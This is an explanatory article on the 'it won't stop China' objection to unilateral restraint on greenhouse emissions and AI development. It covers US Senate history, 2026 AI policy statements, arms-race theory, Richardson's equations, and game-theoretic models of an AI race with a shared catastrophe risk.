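# "It won't stop China": arms races and the case against unilateral restraint on AI and emissions

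## The argument and its four premises

"It won't stop China" is a common objection to laws and treaties under which a country would hold back from something profitable or powerful. Opponents of such limits raise it about greenhouse gas emissions, which warm the climate wherever they come from, and about the development of artificial intelligence, which many researchers and some heads of AI companies think could end in catastrophe. In both cases the harm crosses borders and no world authority can order everyone to stop. A country that restrains itself bears the burden at home, while the benefit spreads over the whole world and depends partly on what other countries do. China figures in the argument because it emits more greenhouse gas than any other country and because its AI companies are the closest rivals of the American ones.

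### The argument in climate policy

The US Senate adopted the best-known version of the argument in July 1997. Governments were then negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that would limit emissions from industrial countries but not from developing countries, including China. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced *Senate Resolution 98* (1997), a resolution against signing any treaty that put new limits on industrial countries unless it also put new, scheduled limits on developing countries in the same period. It also opposed signing any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate passed the resolution by 95 votes to 0, with both conditions still in the text.

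Byrd's speech introducing the resolution contains nearly everything people have said on the subject since. He complained that China "has resisted all efforts to include her as a responsible party" and predicted that its emissions would overtake America's by 2015, which they did in about 2006. Without the developing countries, he said, the aims of the treaty would be "largely frustrated". Factories and their jobs would move to places without limits, and he said West Virginia had already seen too much of that. He added that rules good enough for developed countries should be good enough for developing ones.

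Byrd was open to a climate treaty. He praised Vice President Al Gore's work on the negotiations and thought the sacrifice might be bearable "if all nations will pull together". Hagel, by contrast, called the need for the treaty "questionable" and said that scientists had not come close to establishing a problem. He was speaking in the debate on the day of the vote, printed in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). The unanimous vote therefore included both senators who wanted a wider treaty and senators who wanted none, since both groups could support the demand that other countries be bound too.

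Byrd (1998) recounted in *Global Climate Change* that a group of senators led by Hagel went to Kyoto with the American delegation. But the protocol agreed there set no limits for developing countries, and the Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, giving the Senate's two reasons almost word for word: it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and it would seriously harm the American economy. Canada left in 2011, and its environment minister said that a protocol covering neither the United States nor China could not work. In 2017 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, under which every country sets its own target. He objected that China could go on raising its emissions for 13 years, and said that two weeks of Chinese emissions would wipe out the American reductions expected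 in 2030. When he withdrew the country again in 2025, he said that the United States would not sabotage its own industries while China polluted freely.

Leaders of smaller emitters have used a version of the argument based on their country's small share of world emissions. Scott Morrison, then prime minister of Australia, used it to argue that cuts achieve little. He said during the 2019 bushfires that a country with 1.3% of world emissions could not have changed the fire season by doing more or less. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister of Britain, used it to argue that cuts are unfair. He asked in 2023 how it could be right to demand more sacrifice of the British than of others when their share was under 1%.

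### The argument in AI policy

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the White House presented AI as a race for global dominance. It argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so it called for removing rules that slow American developers down.

The argument reached a much wider public in September 2026. Safety researchers had warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay asking AI companies to slow progress. Members of Congress and others pressed Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, to bring the House back to pass a law on safeguards, but he refused. He told CNN that if Congress stepped in, "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). On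 NBC the same day, he asked for "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge would be a national security threat (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

Two days later Johnson again ruled out a moratorium, because "we will lose our edge to China". But he said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." Both remarks appear in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise wanted America to stay ahead of China, but he said that the AI companies "can slow down any time they want to" and that the government would not shield them from liability, as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

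These statements are hard to reconcile, because Chinese developers would gain as much ground on American companies that slowed down by choice as on companies that slowed down by law. They could be reconciled on the grounds that a company can speed up again the day a rival gets close, whereas a statute takes months to repeal. But the reason Johnson gave on CNN had nothing to do with China. He said Congress is "less qualified" than the companies to know the details of the technology, which is a view about who should decide on a slowdown.

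Some Chinese commentators make a similar argument about the United States. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted the telecom analyst Ma Jihua on the American companies' appeals: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma assumed that the United States will not hold back, as American speakers assume of China, and he read its talk of restraint as a way to keep its advantage. He did not say that China must therefore race.

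### Four premises and a conclusion

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The response premise: China will act the same whatever we do.
2. The futility premise: our restraint therefore does not reduce the harm.
3. The loss premise: by holding back we pay a serious cost or fall behind.
4. The fairness premise: no one should have to bear such a cost alone.

Conclusion: we should not hold back on our own.

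Few speakers state all four premises, and the conclusion does not depend on all of them. If restraint achieves nothing and requires a large sacrifice, that is reason enough to reject it, whether or not it is unfair. Someone who accepts that restraint would do some good can still refuse because others ought to share the burden. Restraint can also lead to a loss that outweighs a real reduction in harm, for instance if a hostile government gained a decisive military advantage.

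"It won't stop China" can mean that restraint is useless, that it is dangerous, or that it is unfair. Each complaint can be true while the other two are false. If a country closes a single loss-making aluminium smelter and a foreign smelter with the same emissions takes over its orders, the closure does nothing for the climate, but it endangers nobody and costs the country nothing. If a country stops testing a weapon that might explode by accident, its citizens are safer from accidents but may be more exposed to attack. If a country cuts its emissions at moderate expense and no industry moves abroad, the cut helps the climate and leaves the country secure, but its taxpayers have a grievance because neighbouring countries benefit without contributing.

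Speakers pass from one complaint to another without marking the change. Byrd went from frustrated goals to lost jobs to fairness within a few minutes. In the AI debate, Johnson objected that a slower American pace would be dangerous, not that it would fail to make AI safer. Leavy (2026) also argued from danger in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, writing that Amodei's plan would hurt American chances both of reaching superintelligence first and of supplying the freely downloadable models on which other countries build. In the climate debate, opponents of restraint rely more on the claims that it is useless and unfair, along with its economic cost. A reply to one complaint may not answer another. Proof that American emission cuts are not cancelled abroad would answer one of Hagel's points but not Sunak's question, and proof that an American slowdown would lower the risk of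 an accident would not address Johnson's worry.

### Kinds of restraint

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from dropping the words "on our own" from the conclusion above. Unilateral restraint means holding back without any promise that rivals will do the same. Conditional restraint means holding back only if, or only as long as, named others do too. Mutual restraint means that the parties hold back together after each has promised to. At most, the four premises count against unilateral restraint. The word "unless" made the Byrd-Hagel resolution, on its face, an offer of conditional restraint, although its second test allowed the United States to refuse even a treaty that bound everybody.

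A measure can be mutual among some parties and unilateral towards others. The Kyoto Protocol was mutual among the industrial countries but unilateral with respect to China. If an American law slowed every American AI company, none of them would have to fear the others pulling ahead, but the law would still be unilateral with respect to other countries.

Scott Alexander, a writer on science and AI, satirized this omission in his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China, transparent and enforceable on both sides, and the opponent replies that a unilateral pause would let China destroy America. The supporter then guesses at the real objection: China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, the world might forgo the benefits of better AI, or people might lose the chatbots they already use. He answers each one. On the chatbots, for example,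 he says a pause would stop the training of new models but leave existing ones running. Each time, the opponent repeats that pausing alone would be foolish. The supporter's guesses are serious objections to a mutual pause, but the opponent never makes one.

Alexander's supporter claims that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause, and quotes three sources. The campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the aim is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at protests for a pause, sets out a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, then the rest of the world.

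The three quotations do not represent the whole movement. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban the construction of more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, without any Chinese promise in return. Not all opponents argue as Alexander's do, either. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Free Beacon, argues against a treaty on the grounds that there were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and four more states have since built the bomb. It applies its line that "unilateral disarmament does not work" only to the Sanders bill, which is unilateral.

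Restraint also varies in degree. A halt stops the activity, with or without an end date, while a slower pace lets it continue with delays, tests before release or a cap on growth. Kyoto would have limited emissions without coming close to ending them. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a slower pace, with outside evaluators in the laboratories and checks before release, while Johnson warned about an "emergency moratorium". A claim that holds for a moratorium may not hold for a slower pace, because a country that is well ahead can lose a few months and still be ahead.

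A person's response to a proposed mutual arrangement shows whether they object to restraint as such or only to restraint without China. Johnson rejected a transnational agency for AI but expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another". By November the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents, and Bessent expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither step slows either country down. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A leader with that motive has a reason to refuse limits even if China offers to accept them too.

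### The offset rate

How much restraint achieves is partly a matter of arithmetic. The offset rate is the share of one party's restraint that is cancelled because others do more:

net reduction = own cut × (1 − offset rate)

If a country cuts its emissions by 100 units and the offset rate is 20%, other countries emit 20 units more as a result, and the world emits 80 units less than it otherwise would have. At a rate of 100%, the cut has no effect on world emissions, and above 100% it increases them, which can happen if factories move to places where they pollute more per tonne of product.

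"It won't stop China" is true whether the offset rate is 0%, 20% or 100%, because China can go on emitting after the American cut in each case. The futility premise is a much stronger claim. It holds only if the rate is close to 100%, and most estimates for emissions are far below that. Trump's comparison with two weeks of Chinese emissions shows that the American cut was small next to China's total, but it doesn't show what the offset rate is. A small cut still lowers total emissions unless it is fully offset. Morrison's 1.3% figure has the same limitation.

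For emissions, the response premise even works against the futility premise. If China and other countries will act the same whatever America does, the offset rate is zero and an American cut of 100 lowers world emissions by the full 100. The cut can be futile only if other countries react by burning more, as they would if they took in Byrd's departing factories. Hagel conflated the two ideas when he told the Senate that, with developing countries left out, emissions would keep rising "and we would see no net reductions". World emissions can rise from year to year and still be lower than they would have been without the treaty. A draft report for the Department of Energy, which he quoted in the same speech, gave him better support. It found that limits on six American industries, including steel, cement and aluminium, would mainly shift output and emissions to countries outside the treaty.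 That implies a high offset rate, though the finding covers only these energy-intensive industries and not the whole economy.

With AI the two premises can support each other. Some of the harm adds up as emissions do, so fewer badly secured American models would mean fewer accidents with American models, whatever China does. But one developer anywhere might be enough to cause the harm that people fear most, and China could then bring it about simply by carrying on as planned. An American pause could still delay that harm. Suppose American companies would build such a system in January and Chinese companies in July of the same year, and the Americans stop for twelve months. If China changes nothing, the world still gets the system six months later than it would have. That delay is half the length of the pause, and the pause would be futile only if it produced almost no delay.

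## How arms races start and keep going

The argument that restraint "won't stop China" assumes that China will act the same way whatever the United States does. Most theories of arms races start from the opposite assumption, that each side builds because the other does. If that holds for AI, China would change what it does whether the United States slowed down or sped up.

### The security dilemma

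The political scientist John Herz named the basic mechanism in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no higher authority to protect them fear attack from one another and gather power to be safe. Their neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which sets off what Herz called a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". The circle can begin even if nobody in it wants to conquer anyone.

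Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that a state that arms for its own protection often threatens others, whereas a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring the British nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked how vulnerable the Germans already were.

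Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If it does, a frightened state does best to attack rather than wait to find out what a neighbour's build-up is for. The second is whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A fortress is clearly defensive because it can't be used to invade, whereas tanks can be used to invade even if their owner intends them only for defence.

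| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell offensive from defensive arms** | Arms races are likely, and in a crisis each side gains by striking first | The dilemma is weaker, because arms protect their owner more than they threaten others |
| **Others can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can choose defensive arms, but an aggressor may still succeed | Peaceful states can all feel secure, and an aggressor's choice of weapons gives warning |

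Beliefs about these variables matter as much as the facts. Before 1914, European leaders believed the attacker would win because Bismarck's victories had been short and easy, so they behaved as in the top left of the table. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis judged that they could have been in the safest of the four situations if they had understood their technology.

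AI belongs in the top row of the table, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a country repair its own systems or break into another's, and a foreign observer can't tell from the size of a data centre which it is for. AI is hard to place within that row because it is unsettled whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. Greenhouse gas emissions hardly raise the dilemma, since one country's coal plants give its neighbours no security reason to burn more coal.

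Some rivalries are more than misunderstandings between frightened states. Jervis noted that Britain and France kept a relaxed military posture between the wars, which would have left both sides secure if Germany had been content with its borders. He later argued that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War either. Gavin writes in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that this conclusion stunned him.

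### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described an arms race with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure fatigue and expense, which hold each country back more as its own arms grow. The constants g and h represent each country's motives that don't depend on the rival's arms, and are positive if the country has grievances and negative if it is content.

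The two levels settle down if ab is greater than kl, that is, if the brakes are stronger than the reactions. Suppose that each country eventually adds half a unit for every unit its rival adds. One extra unit on the first side then leads the second to add half a unit, which leads the first to add a quarter, and the additions shrink towards zero. If each country instead adds more than one unit for every unit its rival adds, the additions get larger and both levels rise without limit. Jervis argued that some races settle because, where defence has the advantage, a country can restore its security by adding less than its rival did.

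If a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, both sides settle at 2. If the first side then loses its own motive for arming, so that g falls to 0, it settles at 0.67 and its rival at 1.33. The rival's own motive, h, is unchanged, but it arms less because it has less to react to. The first side has cut its arms by 1.33 and the second has added a further cut of 0.67, so the offset rate is minus 50%.

If l = 0, the rival does not respond to the first side's level, which is what the response premise assumes. With the other values as before, the rival stays at 1 whether the first side holds 1.5 units (g = 1) or 0.5 (g = 0). The response premise therefore claims that l is zero for China's AI programme and that h alone drives it. A speaker who says that China is racing because America is ahead has assumed a positive l and cannot also rely on the premise.

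Richardson took k and l to be positive, so his model leaves out a rival that speeds up when it sees a chance to overtake. Such a rival would have a negative l, and it would respond to the other side's restraint by building more arms. People like Johnson worry about this possibility, and the equations can't be used to rule it out because Richardson assumed from the start that it doesn't happen.

Richardson tested the model on the years before 1914, treating France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. His figures, reproduced in the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, show the four countries' combined defence budgets rising from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the total, the four points lay close to a straight line. The line implied that spending would have held steady at about £195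 million, risen from any higher level and fallen from any lower one. If the model were exactly right, a combined budget £5 million smaller in 1909 would have led to disarmament instead of an arms race.

Four data points cannot support that conclusion. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that budgets would grow in the same way if arms lobbies in each country pushed them up, even if neither country reacted to the other. Economists have fitted such equations to many pairs of rivals and found limited evidence of a stable relationship. The evidence was stronger for India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear.

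This record partly supports the response premise, because a country whose arms depend mainly on domestic lobbies will not disarm when its rival does. But it doesn't show that l is zero. A government may react strongly to one weapon and ignore another, or react years later, and a fixed equation would capture neither pattern. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

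### Racing against a guess

Governments react to what they believe about each other's arms, rather than to the real levels used in the equations. American beliefs were badly wrong in two of the best-known arms races of the twentieth century.

The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would have one first. Its planners worried about a two-year German lead. Unless they had firm evidence otherwise, they assumed that Germany's best scientists were at work with the full capacity of German industry behind them, according to the Nuclear Museum. This assumption was harder to correct because the project's leaders would tell military intelligence nothing about atomic energy, which left intelligence officers unable to judge what the Germans were doing.

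The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. They never built up an industrial programme. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the American mission sent to investigate the German effort, learned this from documents at Strasbourg in November 1944. In a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he wrote that this was eight months before the first American test. The Manhattan Project continued, since by then it had its own momentum and the war with Japan as a justification.

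For nearly two years, Germany had largely dropped out of the race, and the other side kept working just as hard because it didn't know. Germany gave up for practical reasons and had no wish to reassure anyone, but the case is still a reason not to simply assume that rivals will reciprocate restraint, since they can't respond to restraint they don't know about.

The "missile gap" began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and soon afterwards launched the first satellites. American analysts judged that the missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash effort, according to a CIA history (1975). John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. American intelligence agencies estimated 50 to 100 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, though individual views ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a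 document published by the Office of the Historian. In September 1961, with much better information, they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The new estimate, in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), did not change their view of Soviet medium-range missiles.

A government that assumes the worst whenever it lacks information will keep racing against a rival that has slowed down or never started. Assuming the worst was still a defensible policy towards Hitler, and analysts sometimes underestimate a threat. Houghton notes in a dissertation on atomic intelligence that American officials thought 1953 the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, which arrived almost four years earlier.

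### Whether America described an AI race or helped create one

Critics of American AI policy think the same thing has happened with China. American fears of losing a race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018 while arguing against restrictions on his own industry. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for far more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this history.

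The contest gained a more specific goal in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both published essays arguing that democracies had to reach the most powerful AI first. Such arguments rest on the idea that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work, could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. A congressional commission then recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

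People who hold this view cite China's declared ambition and how close its companies have come. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said it proved the race was very competitive. Some advocates accept that an American crash programme might provoke a Chinese one but still think it worthwhile. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that they more often say China would race whatever America did, which is the response premise.

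The critics reply that China has been racing to spread AI through industry, not to build AGI. Its main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on industrial use and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. Public plans are weak evidence, since a government with a secret programme would leave it out of them. Stronger evidence is that Beijing had made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power. Transformer calls this a necessary condition for a serious state effort, and it would be difficult to hide. Several Chinese companies said they were pursuing AGI, but with far less money than their US rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

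Critics also say the story suited the people who told it. Opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Such motives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't make it false. Transformer grants that some advocates believe what they say.

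The critics have better evidence that Americans exaggerated the race than that they helped create it, which would require China to have reacted to them. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the American AI Action Plan, with its opening line about global dominance, made life very hard for those in China who wanted safety rules, but this is only one person's remark. The critics' two claims are also in tension. If seven or eight years of race talk and three years of chip controls had still not turned Beijing towards AGI, it must have reacted slowly or weakly to American behaviour. The critics can fairly answer that an openly declared American crash programme would provoke China much more than speeches did.

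Even Sacks, who wants American dominance, has argued for selling chips to China because cutting it off gives it a reason to make its own. If he is right, China adjusts its AI industry in response to American policy.

### An experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online for a small race of this kind, in which each played a company developing a technology. In every round, the two players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. An unsafe choice also immediately earned 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe choice earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who finished ahead won 100 units,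 worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With the 90% maximum and a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 units each. If both always chose unsafe development, each could expect about 7. But a player who chose unsafe development only once against an always-safe opponent would win the whole prize, with a 10% risk of a setback.

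The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum was 10% and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Two predictions that the researchers had registered beforehand failed. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play.

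The strongest predictor in the main analysis was the opponent's previous move. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would do so were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to roughly 70%. Fernández Domingos and Han found this only when they explored the data after their predictions had failed. In the type of statistical model they had registered, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the player's own previous move was the stronger predictor. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development next, but the result was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113).

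A game like this can show that a mechanism is possible. These players had no history of enmity and no fear of attack, yet many of them still seem to have followed a stranger into risk for a £2 prize. That is some reason to think rivals respond to each other, but it doesn't measure l for China or the United States. Unlike governments, the players saw every move their opponent made and could not talk, inspect each other or sign an agreement. Each setback also affected only one player, whereas a disaster with advanced AI could harm both countries. A government that took that danger seriously would have a reason for caution that the players lacked.

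## When holding back is rational in a two-country contest

A disaster that would strike both countries gives each a reason for caution. Whether that reason is strong enough to justify holding back depends on how each government ranks four outcomes. If one country builds while its rival holds back, the builder gets the temptation payoff (T) and the rival gets the sucker's payoff (S). Each gets the reward (R) if both hold back and the punishment (P) if both build.

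### Three games

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Each country does better by building whatever its rival does, although both prefer mutual restraint to mutual building. In a stag hunt, they still have that preference, but R > T and P > S, so each country does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint and mutual building are then both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. In a third game, which some theorists call harmony, R > T and S > P, so a country does best to hold back whatever its rival does.

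In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) showed how a technology's danger can turn one game into another. In her example, two players each have ten units of wealth. Building the technology costs one unit, and a player who builds it alone takes everything the other has. Grace then added a chance that if either player builds it, the wealth of both is destroyed.

| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | T | R | P | S | Game |
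|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Restraint is best whatever the other does |

When destruction is certain, even a country that knows the other will build has no reason to build too, because it would suffer the same loss and also have to pay to build.

In some contests, neither player gains from an agreement that both hold back. In a single round of the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the payoffs ran T > P > R > S. Game theorists call this order deadlock, because both players prefer racing together to holding back together. Only the risk of a setback at the end could make mutual safety the better outcome. When that risk was at most 10%, two players who always chose unsafe development could still expect about 61 units each, compared with 59 for two who always chose safe development.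 A government that saw AI this way would refuse even a treaty that bound both countries.

### A model with a shared catastrophe

Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, argued in 2026 that deterrence can't restrain AI the way it restrains nuclear weapons. A country can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, but on the campaigners' own view, building AGI is the same act as "firing" it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that mutual restraint could work only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50%.

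An essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), answers Ash with a simple model. Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that its makers control, L the value of losing to such an AI, and D the value of a catastrophe in which the winner loses control. Let q be the probability of that catastrophe if anyone builds. Each side has an even chance of winning if both build, and nothing happens if neither does. The payoffs are:

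R = 0

T = (1 − q)W + qD

S = (1 − q)L + qD

P = ½(1 − q)(W + L) + qD

The game changes type where T equals R, that is, where (1 − q)W + qD = 0. Solving for q gives the threshold:

q* = W / (W − D)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below q*, where a country gains by building while the other pauses, and a stag hunt above q*, where it loses by doing so. If W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, so that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, q* is 10%.

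| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| T: build while the rival pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| R: both pause | 0 | 0 |
| P: both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| S: pause while the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Ash's 50% is the right threshold only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as winning would be good. For someone who thinks it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The value of losing, L, doesn't appear in the formula. However bad losing would be, it is no reason to break a pause that the other side is keeping, because neither side wins while both pause.

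Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already called the race a "trust dilemma", partly because they counted great-power war, as well as loss of control, among its dangers. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also see a stag hunt, but they argue mainly from the gains of trade and cooperation. That is a weaker argument, since a country might hope to enjoy those gains and race anyway.

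None of this supports unilateral restraint, because a country does worse by pausing if its rival will build regardless. At q = 20%, it gets −1.80 if it builds too and −2.60 if it pauses. The difference, P − S, equals ½(1 − q)(W − L), which is positive whenever winning is better than losing and catastrophe is less than certain. It doesn't depend on D, because catastrophe is equally likely whether one country builds or both do. The stag hunt therefore supports mutual limits, or restraint on condition that the rival joins in.

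A lone pause also doesn't help the world in this model. At q = 20%, the two countries' payoffs add up to −3.60 whether one builds or both do, so the pause only gives the prize to the rival. The futility premise is true here because the essay assumes that the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will defeat or prevent any later one, so a second builder adds no danger. The model also leaves out time, so a pause that delayed the catastrophe by six months would not change the payoffs.

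A government seldom knows what its rival will do, which weakens this result. At a risk of q = 20%, pausing is better than building by 1.00 if the rival pauses and worse by 0.80 if the rival builds, so pausing is the better bet if the chance that the rival builds is below about 56%, even without any promise. At q = 12%, just over the threshold, that chance has to be below about 19%. If losing were as bad as catastrophe (L = −9), it would have to be below 20% even at q = 20%.

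### What would make pausing alone rational

Suppose that each builder independently has a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe, so two builders together create a 36% risk. With the same values as before, a country whose rival builds has an expected payoff of −3.24 if it joins the race and −2.60 if it pauses. Pausing becomes the better choice against such a rival once the risk per builder exceeds about 11%, barely above the 10% at which mutual restraint becomes stable.

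The essay's author accepted in a comment that restraint could become the best choice for both sides if the losing side's AI might also cause the catastrophe. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that a country should always speed up if it expects its rival to. One limitation they list is that, in their model, one country speeding up is enough to create the full risk. So the case against pausing alone depends heavily on the technological claim that a second racer adds hardly any risk. That claim is plausible if the first superintelligence would shut down all others, but not if several would exist side by side.

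Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make a different case for pausing alone in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Their model has four variables: how far one country is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how much harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do compared with the value of a safe win, and how uncertain the technology is. In the model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, and a country that pauses and wins has none. They based the 15% loosely on expert surveys. The median estimate for human extinction in those surveys is about 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad.

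The model produces four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race, as they do in a prisoner's dilemma. Trust is a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Subversion is lopsided, because the front-runner is frightened enough to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. Which world the countries are in depends on two thresholds for each of them: the cost of catastrophe at which it should pause if its rival pauses, and the higher cost at which it should pause even if its rival races. If the winner takes all, the formulas give these values, as multiples of the value of a safe win:

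| Position | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the rival, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level with the rival, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Front-runner with a 90% chance of winning, low uncertainty | Any cost | 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning, low uncertainty | 3.7 | 16.8 |

In a level contest with low uncertainty, a country that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, because the racing country will probably win anyway. A catastrophe has to be almost nine times as bad as winning is good before pausing alone is worthwhile. A front-runner that pauses alone still wins two times in three, and the risk falls from 15% to 5%. If a catastrophe is more than 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, the laggard's best reply to that pause is to pause as well.

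These results depend heavily on the level of uncertainty, which nobody knows how to measure for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Moving from low to moderate uncertainty lowers the threshold for a level contest from 8.9 to 2.2. The word "pause" is also misleading, since a country that had stopped development completely could not win. The model describes something closer to slow and perfectly safe development, so it supports the case for a front-runner taking more care better than the case for it halting.

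Restraint can also free up effort for work that makes the rival safer. In one of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and a side that puts everything into safety gives up any chance of winning. Given Grace's assumptions about how well each side would use its victory, the best policy is still to put everything into safety, because that takes the rival halfway to a safe system. Grace calls these models "flawed in many ways" and claims only that the right speed is much less obvious than talk of a race suggests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise calls for the United States to work on safety both on its own and with China.

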